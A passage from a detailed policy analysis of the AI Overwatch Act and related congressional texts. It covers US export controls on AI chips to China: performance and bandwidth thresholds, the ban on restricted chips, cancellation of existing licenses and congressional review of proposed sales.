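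That conclusion holds for the introduced text, the Senate bill and Mast's amendment, but it may not hold for the version in the final defense bill. Senator Jim Banks's office says the version in the Senate's defense bill codifies the controls in the H200 rule. BIS wrote that rule for chips classified under 3A090, which does not include the H20. If the negotiators kept the classification numbers and dropped the separate bandwidth test, BIS could license the H20 without telling Congress.

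### Why bandwidth matters for running models

Despite its low computing power, the H20 is worth restricting because its fast memory lets it generate text quickly. To produce each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, a chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens per second, compared with at most 69 for the H200.

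The arithmetic takes far less time. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 140 billion, and the H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so it could produce about 2,100 tokens per second if memory were no constraint. Because memory bandwidth is the limit, the H20 runs this model for one user at 83 percent of the H200's speed, despite having only 15 percent of its TPP. A chip at the bill's threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second could produce 20 tokens per second.

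Commercial operators get more out of a chip by serving many users at once. The chip reads the weights once and uses them for everyone's next token, so arithmetic speed matters more and the H200's lead over the H20 grows. Memory still matters, because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, which grows with the length of the text. Long documents and AI agents that work for hours therefore put particular pressure on memory. The H20 is much weaker in training, where the chip reuses each weight across large amounts of data.

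Interconnect bandwidth matters when a model is too big for one chip and the operator has to spread its weights over several, because the chips must exchange intermediate results for every token. The combined threshold of 1,700 gigabytes per second prevents a manufacturer from pushing both memory and interconnect bandwidth to just under their separate limits. For example, a chip with 1,399 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth could have only about 300 of interconnect bandwidth before reaching the combined threshold.

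Manufacturers already design chips around these thresholds. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing another chip for China, the RTX6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below the bill's threshold of 1,400.

The bill does not define "interconnect bandwidth", so it is unclear whether the test counts traffic in one direction or both. Manufacturers usually advertise the sum of the two. The H20's advertised 900 gigabytes per second, for example, is 450 in each direction. If the test counts only one direction, a chip's advertised bandwidth could be almost twice the threshold without the chip reaching it.

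The test might also cover chips that have little to do with AI arithmetic. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, which directs traffic between servers in a data center, moves 6,400 gigabytes per second and contains several small processors. A literal reading of the test could cover it, because the bill requires only "1 or more digital processing units" and enough interconnect bandwidth. The drafters probably did not intend this, and BIS could avoid covering such chips by counting only the links between AI processors.

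The bill measures only DRAM, the type of memory in HBM stacks and ordinary memory modules, so some fast memory does not count. The AI chip company Groq built its first chip with a different type, SRAM, on the processor die itself, and advertised a bandwidth of 80,000 gigabytes per second. That chip would still be covered, because its 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second give it a TPP of 6,000. A chip with the same design but less processing power might not be covered.

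### Chips for gamers, cars and workstations

All three texts exclude chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in" data centers, however powerful they are. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 6,700 and a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second, so it meets both the TPP and memory tests for coverage. The Act would still not cover it as long as it counts as a gaming product.

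BIS's rule is stricter. A chip that is not for data centers falls outside 3A090 only if its TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 5090 would therefore stay under BIS's existing controls, but the bill would not require individual licenses for it or notice to Congress of its sale to China.

The exclusion also helps carmakers. Nvidia's Thor processors, which several Chinese companies use for driver assistance, have a TPP of roughly 4,100 in their most powerful versions. A single-die data center chip with that TPP would be covered. BIS also leaves chips like Thor out of 3A090 because they aren't for data centers.

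The phrase "designed or marketed" refers to the seller's intentions, although the risk comes from how buyers use the chips. Nvidia's license for its GeForce gaming software prohibits most data center use, which supports the case that GeForce cards are not data center products, but buyers can ignore the license. After BIS restricted the RTX 4090 in 2023, Tom's Hardware reported that workshops in China were taking the gaming cards apart and rebuilding them with coolers suited to servers.

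It is also unclear whether the exclusion depends on the silicon die or the finished product. Nvidia uses the same die design, GB202, in the RTX 5090 gaming card and in the RTX PRO 6000, which comes in workstation and server editions. If BIS looked at the finished product, the server edition would be covered, but the gaming card and workstation edition would not. If it looked at the die, all three might be covered, since Nvidia markets the server edition for data centers.

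The bill refers both to chips and to "products containing" them, which supports treating each product separately. That reading would be easier for companies to apply, but it would also let a manufacturer sell nearly the same hardware under another name. BIS would therefore have to decide how much weight to give a product's marketing when, for example, a customer without workstations orders thousands of workstation cards.

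### Ordinary processors

The introduced text had no exclusion for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that every data center needs to run operating systems and most other software. Few CPUs had enough memory bandwidth to be covered when Mast filed his bill. But AMD had announced in June 2025 that its next server CPU, code-named Venice, would have a memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second. Under the introduced text, an ordinary server CPU like that would have needed the same review as an H200.

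The Senate bill and Mast's amendment exclude CPUs and other microprocessors, unless they are GPUs or "similar products", so Venice, a CPU, is not covered. The exclusion is harder to apply to chips that combine CPUs and GPUs. AMD's MI300A has both in one package, but the GPU section handles most of its AI computation, so BIS would have good reason to treat the chip as covered.

The phrase "similar products" almost certainly includes Google's tensor processing units and other custom AI chips. They are not GPUs in the usual sense, but they perform the same multiply-accumulate arithmetic in data centers. Excluding them would defeat the purpose of the bill, and 3A090 already covers such chips if they are powerful enough.

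### "Functionally equivalent"

The vaguest part of the definition covers products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those under 3A090 or 4A090. The bill defines neither phrase and gives only one example, "certain similar products" under the encryption number, 5A002.z, without identifying them.

The phrases matter most for chips that fall just below every numerical threshold. The L20, a smaller chip that Nvidia prepared for China alongside the H20, meets none of the bill's numerical tests. According to specifications that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, it performs 239 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 1,912. Its die is about 609 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 3.14, just under the 3.2 threshold. Its memory bandwidth is 864 gigabytes per second, and it has no fast link to other chips.

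But the L20 uses the same die design as Nvidia's L40S, a data center chip that does fall under 3A090, and the L20 runs the same software more slowly. A lawyer for a company that wanted to restrict a competitor's sales could plausibly call the two chips "substantially similar".

The best argument against that reading is that it would make the thresholds pointless. If a chip counted as similar because it did the same work at a lower speed, nearly every data center GPU would be covered, and Congress would have had no reason to set a density of 3.2. The encryption example also suggests a narrower purpose of catching products that perform like a 3A090 chip but have a different control number.

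But the bill's preceding clause already covers "related" control numbers. If "functionally equivalent" meant only products under those numbers, the phrase would add almost nothing, and courts usually try to give every phrase in a law some effect. A middle reading would cover a product with different technology or packaging that delivers the same useful performance as a 3A090 chip, including one engineered to score low on the official formula. That reading would probably not cover the L20, because it really is slower.

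BIS would largely decide how to read these phrases. Exporters first classify their own products, and they can ask BIS for an official classification before they ship. An administration that favored sales could read the phrases narrowly, and a later one could read them more broadly without waiting for the bill's lock on technical thresholds to expire. Section 1762 of the 2018 law lets BIS skip public comment and exempts its export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency actions, so companies would have little chance of overturning either reading in court.

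## Which chips could not be sold at all, and for how long?

BIS could license most covered chips after notifying Congress, but it would have to refuse every license to sell a smaller group of more powerful or newer chips to a country of concern. The bill as introduced had no such ban, so BIS could have approved Nvidia's B200 by the same procedure as the H200.

Mast added this group of chips, which the bill calls "restricted integrated circuits", in his January substitute as a concession to the Democrats. In doing so, he adopted part of the approach of Meeks's RESTRICT Act, which had 15 Democratic cosponsors and no Republican ones, according to *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies (RESTRICT) Act*, a page in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science legislation.

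### The definition of a restricted chip

The Senate bill and Mast's June amendment define restricted chips in the same words. A covered chip is restricted, whatever its age, if it has either of the following:

- a TPP of 21,000 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 21 or more.

Much lower limits apply to a chip "first marketed for sale after January 1, 2026". Such a chip is restricted if it meets any of the three processing tests for covered chips, so a modern single-die chip is restricted once its TPP reaches 2,400. A chip's bandwidth can make it covered but does not affect whether it is restricted. A server that contains a restricted chip is also restricted, and the exclusions for CPUs and for products not meant for data centers still apply.

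The density limit of 21 keeps chipmakers from getting around the TPP limit with smaller chips. A half-size Blackwell die would have a TPP of about 15,000, less than the H200's, but its density would still be about 37, so BIS would have to refuse the license.

### Which current chips are restricted

The table applies the definition to the five chips compared earlier and to two other Nvidia products.

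| Chip | Restricted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | No | Below all the limits |
| Nvidia H200 | No | TPP 25 percent below the limit, density 8 percent below |
| AMD MI325X | No | TPP 81 below the limit; density also below it if all the dies count |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 (server edition) | No | TPP about 8,000, density about 11, on the market since 2025 |
| Nvidia B30A | Yes | Above both limits (estimated) |
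| Nvidia B200 | Yes | TPP far above the limit, density slightly above (estimated) |
| Nvidia Rubin | Yes | TPP roughly 140,000, nearly seven times the limit |

The MI325X is only 0.4 percent below the TPP limit of 21,000. BIS set that figure in the H200 rule, almost certainly to allow that chip. The H200 rule has no density limit, but the bill does, so whether BIS could license the MI325X at all would depend on which of its dies count toward its area.

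The provision usually called the "Blackwell ban" would cover the large Blackwell chips that AI companies use to train their models, but not every chip with the Blackwell design. The server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, which uses that design, is weak enough and old enough for BIS to license.

In July 2026 Forkast reported that the B100, the B200 and the GB200 (a module that combines B200 chips with a CPU) were still off limits to China, and that the government was still reviewing the B30A. The bill would settle that review by requiring BIS to refuse licenses for the B30A.

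### Chips released after January 1, 2026

Under the H200 rule, BIS already presumes it will deny a license for a chip that went on sale after the rule. The bill would require BIS to deny a license for any new chip that met the processing tests.

The B30A shows how much difference the date makes. If it had been on the market before 2026, BIS could license it once Nvidia cut its TPP from about 30,000 to about 17,000, which would bring the density of its roughly 810-square-millimeter die below 21. The reduced chip would still be slightly more powerful than the H200. But the B30A would be a new chip, so Nvidia would have to cut its TPP below 2,400, a reduction of 92 percent.

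Khawam explains that the date test addresses the risk of chipmakers designing products just below the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. He concludes that "future chips cannot be designed around the rules." That is true of a chip designed with a TPP of 20,999, but not of a new chip like the H20, which would fall below even the limits for new chips.

Nvidia could therefore release a new chip with the H20's processing power and the B200's memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. Running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights for a single user, it could produce up to 114 tokens per second, compared with 69 for the H200. The chip would be covered because of its bandwidth, so BIS would have to notify Congress but could license it. Adding the bandwidth tests to the limits for new chips would close this gap.

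The date test would also let BIS keep licensing the H200 indefinitely while requiring it to refuse a new chip with a third of the H200's TPP. As Nvidia and AMD stop making their older products, fewer American AI chips would be eligible for a license. Eventually, apart from leftover stock, China could buy only chips with roughly the H20's processing power.

The bill does not define "first marketed". If Nvidia sold the H200's processor with more memory under a new name, BIS would have to decide whether that was a new chip. The bill also does not specify where a chip must have been marketed, whereas the H200 rule requires the chip to have been on sale in the United States. A chip that a company had marketed only in China before 2026 would apparently count as an old one.

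### A ban without a waiver

The ban would have "no exceptions, no waivers, no congressional review," as Khawam puts it. BIS could not approve a sale of B200s to China even if the President wanted it as part of a trade deal and the congressional committees agreed. The sale would be possible only if Congress changed the law, or if BIS changed the thresholds once the law allowed it to.

Congress has banned exports by law before, but it has sometimes let the president waive the ban. Khawam cites section 40 of the Arms Export Control Act, which prohibits arms exports to governments that sponsor terrorism. The president can waive that prohibition after notifying Congress and determining that the sale is essential to US national security, but the AI Overwatch Act has no equivalent waiver.

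### Where the "two-year ban" comes from

When the committee approved the bill in January, Axios reported a "two-year ban", and the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026) also describes a two-year prohibition. Bloomberg Government wrote "at least two years", which is closer to the texts.

In the Senate bill and Mast's June amendment, the ban has no end date. Subsection (g) requires the Under Secretary to "deny all licenses" for restricted chips. The two-year period appears only in the definitions, which lock the technical thresholds for 24 months. Khawam describes the same arrangement in the committee text, where denial is mandatory for restricted chips and the thresholds for both categories are locked for at least 24 months. The "two-year ban" therefore almost certainly refers to the lock on the thresholds.

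The ban could last longer than 24 months. It would already apply before the 24-month period began. That period would start when Congress received the national AI strategy, which has no deadline. After the 24 months, the ban would continue at the same thresholds unless BIS changed them.

Khawam wrote in March that the lock would last for most of Trump's second term. If the bill becomes law in late December, a 24-month lock would probably outlast the term, which ends on January 20, 2029. Trump's officials could raise the thresholds only if the Commerce Department delivered the strategy by January 20, 2027, within weeks of the signing.

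### How BIS could change the thresholds

After the 24 months, the Senate bill and the June amendment would let BIS change the thresholds by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, on these conditions:

- The change must have "no adverse impact" on US national security.
- The Operating Committee for Export Policy must approve it by majority vote.
- At least 30 days before the change takes effect, the Secretary of Commerce must consult the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee.
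- By the same deadline, the Secretary must update the AI strategy with the other export control agencies and the Director of National Intelligence, and send the update to the two committees.

The Operating Committee, a panel of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, normally settles disagreements over license applications. If each department has one vote, Commerce would need the support of two others. This would be a weak check on a president, who appoints the heads of all four departments.

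The Secretary would have to consult the two congressional committees, but they could not veto a change. Critics could argue that any sale of a stronger chip to China does some harm and so fails the national security condition. But the bill does not say who decides whether a change meets that condition, and the 2018 law largely shields BIS's decisions from the courts.

The lock applies to both stricter and looser thresholds, but in practice it would mainly stop BIS from allowing more powerful chips. BIS could still tighten its controls by refusing a license for any chip that the bill allows it to approve, or by imposing new license requirements under its existing powers.

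### The two 18-month periods

An 18-month period has appeared twice in the bill's history, with different meanings. In the introduced text, BIS had to wait 18 months after the strategy before it could change the definition of a covered chip. After that, it needed only a majority vote of the Operating Committee. This waiting period was unrelated to a ban, since the introduced text had no restricted category.

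In the defense bill, the 18 months reportedly apply to the ban, which Faisal describes as lasting "at least 18 months".

| Version | Ban on the most powerful chips | Lock on the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced text | None | 18 months after the strategy |
| Committee text | Yes, reported as two years or more | At least 24 months after the strategy |
| Senate bill and June amendment | Yes, with no end date | 24 months after the strategy |
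| Defense bill, as reported | Yes, for at least 18 months | Not reported |

The negotiators may have kept the structure of the Senate bill and shortened the lock from 24 months to 18, which would fit the words "at least". The ban would then continue after 18 months until BIS met the conditions for changing the thresholds. Or the ban itself may expire after 18 months. Faisal's article also says that China's access to the best American chips would close "for a year and a half", which fits an expiry date better.

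If the ban expired, BIS could license Blackwell chips the next day under its ordinary rules, and supporters of the ban would need a new law to stop it. If only the lock expired, the ban would stay in force by default, and the administration would have to justify any change.

Whether the 18 months would end before Trump left office also depends on when they began. If he signed the bill in late December 2026 and they began then, they would end in June 2028, almost seven months before he left office. If they began when the strategy reached Congress, they would end during his term only if that happened by July 20, 2027.

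### Do fixed thresholds age badly?

Computing improves quickly, so a threshold written into law can soon be out of date. The September 2025 proposal would deny licenses at a TPP of 4,800. A House counterpart, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), counted such chips among "the most powerful artificial intelligence chips". Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, already exceeded that level, and the B200's TPP is more than seven times as high. By 2029 a TPP of 21,000 may look just as modest.

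Chinese companies may also reach the threshold themselves, and a ban would then reduce American chipmakers' sales without denying China much. In September 2025 Huawei announced a chip for late 2027 with a TPP of 16,000, calculated from its promised speed, and another for late 2028 with a TPP of 32,000. If Huawei keeps to that schedule, it will pass the threshold of 21,000 at about the time a 24-month lock would end. The threshold would still matter until Huawei could manufacture such a chip in large numbers.

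Supporters of the ban expect the American lead to grow in the meantime. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Older chips also remain useful for a long time. FDD Action says the Chinese developer DeepSeek relied on A100-era computing power, or on chips rented abroad, for its flagship models.

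The thresholds may measure the wrong thing. Nvidia got the H800 and then the H20 below the limits of the time while keeping much of their usefulness. BIS could respond to each new chip with a new rule. But under the bill, it could not add a bandwidth limit to the definition of a restricted chip until the lock ended, although it could still refuse licenses for such a chip.

Supporters of fixed thresholds reply that companies will design chips just below flexible ones. The history of the H800 and H20 only partly supports this, because companies can design chips to fit any published limit, whether Congress or BIS sets it. The bill guards against such designs mainly through its much lower limit for new chips.

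The stronger argument for the lock is that companies can lobby to raise flexible thresholds. Nvidia developed the B30A for China although the chip's estimated TPP is far above BIS's limit, which makes sense only if the company hoped the policy would change. That hope was reasonable, since the administration had reversed its ban on the H20 within three months. A lock would make such a chip a much worse investment.

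Congress has some experience with the drawbacks of fixed rules. Khawam notes that Congress, concerned about technology reaching China, used the defense bill for fiscal year 1999 to move commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's controls to the State Department's stricter ones. American manufacturers later complained of losing customers to European competitors that advertised satellites free of US parts. The defense bill for fiscal year 2013, 14 years later, let the president relax the controls but kept the ban on satellite exports to China.

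## Which buyers would need a license, and what would happen to licenses already granted?

BIS would have to require a license before anyone exported, reexported or transferred a covered chip to a company that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one. For example, sending a covered chip to a company in Frankfurt would require a license if its ultimate parent were headquartered in Beijing.

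The requirement is nearly identical in the introduced text, the Senate bill and Mast's June amendment. It would apply from the day the bill became law, even if BIS had not yet written new regulations.

### Three buyers

If an internet company in Shanghai ordered 1,000 H200s, the seller would need a license because the buyer is in China. The nationality of the buyer's owners makes no difference, so the seller would also need a license if the same order came from the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker.

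Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants the chips for a Malaysian subsidiary that it owns through a holding company in Singapore. The seller would still need a license because the parent at the top of the chain is in China. BIS has used the same parent-company test in its own chip rules since October 2023. The test is based on headquarters because many Chinese technology companies are legally foreign. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, are incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run their businesses from Hangzhou and Shenzhen.

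The third buyer is a Malaysian data center company headquartered in Kuala Lumpur. Its Malaysian founders own 80 percent and a Chinese investor owns 20 percent. A shareholder with 20 percent is not normally a parent company, so the bill would not require a license, even for B200s. BIS's rules might still require one, for instance if the company rented computing power to Chinese customers.

A larger Chinese stake would make the third case harder, because the bill does not define "ultimate parent company". An investor with 51 percent is almost certainly a parent, but one with 40 percent and the right to appoint most of the directors could be too. Elsewhere, the bill caps ownership from countries of concern at 10 percent for any company that wants to become a trusted United States person. The lack of a figure here suggests that the drafters did not mean to count a minority stake by itself.

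The bill does not define "headquarters" either. A Chinese startup could move its head office to Singapore, as the AI company Manus did in 2025, while many of its engineers stayed in China. BIS would have to decide whether a company's headquarters is its registered address or the place where its managers work.

Some sales to Chinese companies would not need a license. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could buy H200s for a data center in Virginia without one, because the chips would not be exported.

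### The list of countries

The introduced text named Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros" as well as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. US forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026, which is probably why the committee text, adopted 18 days later, omitted Venezuela.

The later versions instead let the Secretary of State add countries from Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes Belarus, Myanmar and Venezuela. To add one, the Secretary would only have to designate it and publish a notice in the Federal Register. The bill sets no criteria for the choice.

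The Secretary could choose only from the group as it stood on January 1, 2026. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were not in it, so the Secretary could not add them even if smugglers were sending large numbers of chips through both. The Secretary also could not remove any of the five named countries. If relations with Russia improved, for example, Congress would have to amend the law before BIS could treat Russian buyers like other buyers.

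### No general licenses

A general license is a standing permission that any company may use if it meets the stated conditions. In May 2019, after restricting exports to Huawei, BIS issued a temporary general license that let American companies continue some of their business with Huawei. BIS kept renewing the license until August 2020.

The bill would forbid BIS to meet the license requirement by issuing a single document that covers many buyers. Without the ban, BIS could use one such document to allow H200 sales to every Chinese company that promised not to help the military. Those companies would not have to apply for licenses, so Congress would have no individual sales to review.

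BIS also has "license exceptions", which let a company ship without a license if the sale meets certain conditions. One of them allows sales of some mid-range AI chips to China after the seller notifies BIS. The ban mentions only general licenses, but under the bill BIS "shall require a license" for these sales, which seems to rule out exceptions as well.

An individual license could still cover a very large number of chips. The bill sets no limit per license, and BIS has authorized 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

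### Existing licenses would end at once

On the day the bill became law, it would cancel every existing license to send covered chips to buyers in countries of concern or to their foreign subsidiaries. The texts give companies no time to finish deliveries and make no exception for chips already on a ship or plane. BIS's rules already let it revoke a license without notice, so exporters would probably have little legal ground to object.

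The cancellation would not force anyone to return chips. But if one of Tencent's H200s failed in 2027, Nvidia would need a new license to send a replacement. The bill does not say whether the conditions in a canceled license, such as a ban on military use, would still apply to the buyer.

It is unclear whether the final defense bill will include the cancellation. The reported terms of the leaders' agreement are the 18-month ban and the 30-day review.

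### The H200 licenses

Most of the affected licenses would be for H200s. Mast's committee released BIS's records of the licenses on November 19, 2026, under a provision of the 2018 law that allows disclosure in the national interest. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

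BIS gave these approvals between December 2025 and May 2026. Besides Tencent's 150,000 chips, they included 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). These four companies account for 31 percent of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

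The records started an argument about how carefully BIS had checked the buyers. Every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Mast said Nvidia's applications named two "fake companies", Maginfra and New Matrix, which he suspects are smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. Mast did not say BIS had approved sales involving them, but he said it would be a serious concern if it had. Nvidia replied that its licenses came with strict conditions after a review of more than six months, and BIS said several agencies take part in its decisions.

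Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, defended BIS by saying it had approved only about one chip in four. But the H200 rule's volume cap may explain that ratio better than careful screening does. Khawam had estimated the cap at nearly 900,000 chips, so BIS could not have approved anything close to 3.4 million, even if it had screened very little.

### How many chips have reached China?

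Far fewer chips have reached China than BIS approved. On May 11 the records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped". On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Mast's committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

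A large part of the reason was that China's government had been blocking imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries. However, it required companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware points out in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

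Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips to China under license in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia reportedly planned to charge Chinese customers $27,000 per H200. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, a tenth of the number BIS approved. That fits a Reuters report that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. But the same coverage also said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, which would cost about $16 billion, far more than Nvidia has reported in licensed sales. Either Nvidia and its distributors still own most of those chips,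 or the figure is too high.

The bill's effect on those chips would depend on who owns them. If Tencent already owns them, it could probably move them to its own data center in Shenzhen without a new license, provided that Beijing agreed. Hong Kong counts as part of China, so the chips would stay in the same country, and their user would not change. But if a distributor still owns them, delivering them to Tencent would be an in-country transfer that needs a license, and the bill would have canceled the existing one.

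Canceling the licenses would cost Nvidia little at first, since its forecasts exclude licensed sales of this kind. It would still matter in the longer run because BIS licenses normally last four years. Unless Congress cancels the 2026 licenses, Nvidia could resume shipments under many of them without any notice to Congress.

The bill would also end any licenses for AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H20.

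### The freeze on new licenses

Companies could not immediately get new licenses, because BIS would have to deny every application to sell covered chips to buyers from countries of concern until 14 days after the Secretary of Commerce sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". This freeze would apply to the H20 as well as the more powerful B200.

The introduced text already contained the freeze. The Senate bill and the June amendment would also require BIS to deny each application filed during the freeze within one business day of receiving it. This would stop BIS from collecting applications during the freeze, reviewing them, and approving them all soon after it ended. Companies would have to file again after the freeze and then wait out the 30-day notice to Congress.

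### What the strategy must answer

The Secretary of Commerce would write the strategy with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. It would have to include:

- a plan for the whole government to "win the artificial intelligence race";
- the security and economic consequences if China won;
- the effect of giving countries of concern access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from the United States and its allies;
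- recommended changes to US policy;
- an assessment of what chip exports would do for those countries' military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities;
- an assessment of China's own production of advanced chips in fiscal years 2026 and 2027.

The production assessment has three parts. One compares China's output and capabilities with those of the United States and its allies. Another estimates, as far as possible, what countries of concern could achieve in AI using only chips they made themselves with their own equipment.

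The remaining question is whether China would stop or reduce its efforts to make its own chips if its companies could buy American ones. David Sacks's case for selling chips partly depends on the answer. Some evidence suggests it would not. Khawam reports that Wei Shaojun, a senior official of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media in January 2026 that even with Nvidia imports, "our determination to pursue independent innovation will remain unwavering". Beijing has also reportedly made companies buy Chinese chips alongside American ones. Public statements like Wei's are weak evidence, because China benefits from appearing not to need Nvidia. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports are stronger evidence, because they limited Chinese companies' access to chips they wanted.

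The answer would not affect the freeze, which would end 14 days after Congress received the strategy, whatever it concluded.

The introduced text called the document a "national security strategy" and required less than later versions do. It did not require policy recommendations or a plan to win the race, and it covered Chinese production only in fiscal year 2026. It also listed the Treasury Department and the US Trade Representative among the authors, and the later versions omit both.

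### No deadline

None of the three texts sets a deadline for the strategy, although they do for other work. For example, BIS would have 90 days to seek public comment and issue the rules for trusted United States persons, and the June amendment would give the Defense Department 180 days to report on the Chinese military's use of AI.

A delay would extend both the freeze and the lock on the bill's technical thresholds, since the lock's 24 months begin when Congress receives the strategy. The table assumes that the President signs the bill with the Senate bill's terms on December 31, 2026, and that BIS notifies Congress of a proposed license on the day the freeze ends, which would be very fast.

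| Strategy reaches Congress | Freeze ends | Earliest new license | Earliest change to thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | February 13, 2027 | December 31, 2028 |
| June 30, 2027 | July 14, 2027 | September 12, 2027 | June 30, 2029 |
| December 31, 2027 | January 14, 2028 | February 13, 2028 | December 31, 2029 |
| Never | Never | Never | Never |

In the second row, the wait after the freeze is 60 days instead of 30 because Congress gets more time to review notices sent in summer.

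The production assessment could cause a delay. The U.S. government's fiscal year 2027 ends on September 30, 2027, so complete figures for China's output that year will not exist before October. The Commerce Department could use forecasts, since the bill requires only an "assessment", but officials who wanted to put off H200 sales would have a defensible reason to wait.

An administration that wanted to sell chips could reuse parts of the AI plan that Trump published in July 2025, add short answers to the remaining questions and send the resulting strategy to Congress within weeks. The committees might find it inadequate, but the bill gives them no power to reject it. An administration that opposed the sales could leave the strategy unfinished, which would turn the temporary freeze into an indefinite ban on selling China any covered chip, including the H200.

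## How would Congress review a proposed sale, and could it stop one?

Once the freeze ended, BIS could again license covered chips that fall below the limits of the outright ban, such as the H200. It would first have to send each proposed license to two congressional committees and wait at least 30 days. Congress could use that time to pass a law against the sale, but the President could veto the law, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress has had much the same power over arms sales for 50 years and has never used it to block one.

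### What BIS would send to Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee would receive the company's application and the license that BIS proposed to grant. Under both Mast's June amendment and the Senate bill, the package would include:

- the number of chips, with their control number and technical specifications;
- the final recipient or user;
- all the license conditions;
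- four certifications by the Under Secretary who heads BIS, and the analyses behind them;
- a technical assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI, including market share in models, cloud services and chips.

The certifications cover the US defense industry and its supply of chips, the US lead in computing power, national security in general, and the buyer's ties to foreign military and security services. BIS would prepare the package with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Director of National Intelligence could attach a separate assessment, so the committees might learn if intelligence analysts disagreed with BIS.

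The bill sets no minimum size for the sales Congress would review, so BIS would have to prepare the same package for one replacement H200 as for Tencent's 150,000. BIS expected about 100 applications a year under the H200 rule. If it approved most of them, the committees would receive almost two packages a week.

The introduced text required no general certification on national security, but its supply certification was much harder to meet than the one in the later versions. BIS would have had to certify that memory and other major components were "available in sufficient supply to fulfill the entirety of the demand" of American buyers. No sale, however small, could have met that condition during a memory shortage. The later versions require only that the sale itself not harm American supply.

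The certification on computing power is hard to reconcile with any sale. BIS would have to certify that the sale will not "adversely impact" the US advantage over the buyer's country in total installed processing power. Suppose American data centers held the equivalent of 10 million H200s and Chinese ones held 1 million, a ratio of 10 to 1. If BIS licensed 150,000 more for Tencent, the ratio would fall to 8.7 to 1. A smaller sale would also lower the ratio, though by less.

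BIS would presumably read "adversely impact" as meaning a significant effect. But it would certify each license separately, so it could call the effect of each small license negligible even if their combined effect was significant. Twenty licenses for 7,500 chips each, for example, would add as much to China's computing power as one license for 150,000.

### Could BIS certify a sale to Tencent?

The certification about the buyer is the most demanding of the four. BIS would have to certify that the sale comes with "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" directly or indirectly support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern. The June amendment and the Senate bill add that the US government must have "no information indicating" such support in the past, present or future.

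The certification in the H200 rule covers only how the buyer uses the chips, while the Act's test covers everything the buyer does. If Tencent put its H200s in a data center that only ran video games, the sale could satisfy the H200 rule but would still fail the Act's test if another division of Tencent sold cloud services to a Chinese intelligence agency.

Tencent is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which covers companies that the Chinese military owns or controls and companies that contribute to China's defense industry through "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. Tencent denies that it belongs on the list. But the Pentagon has concluded that the company has such ties, and BIS would have to certify that the US government has no information suggesting that it does.

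A company's past conduct is a further problem because no license condition can change it. Tencent runs WeChat, China's main messaging service, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the police and intelligence agencies. Handing over users' messages would almost certainly count as supporting surveillance. Tencent also could not credibly promise to refuse such requests in future, because a promise to an American exporter does not override Chinese law.

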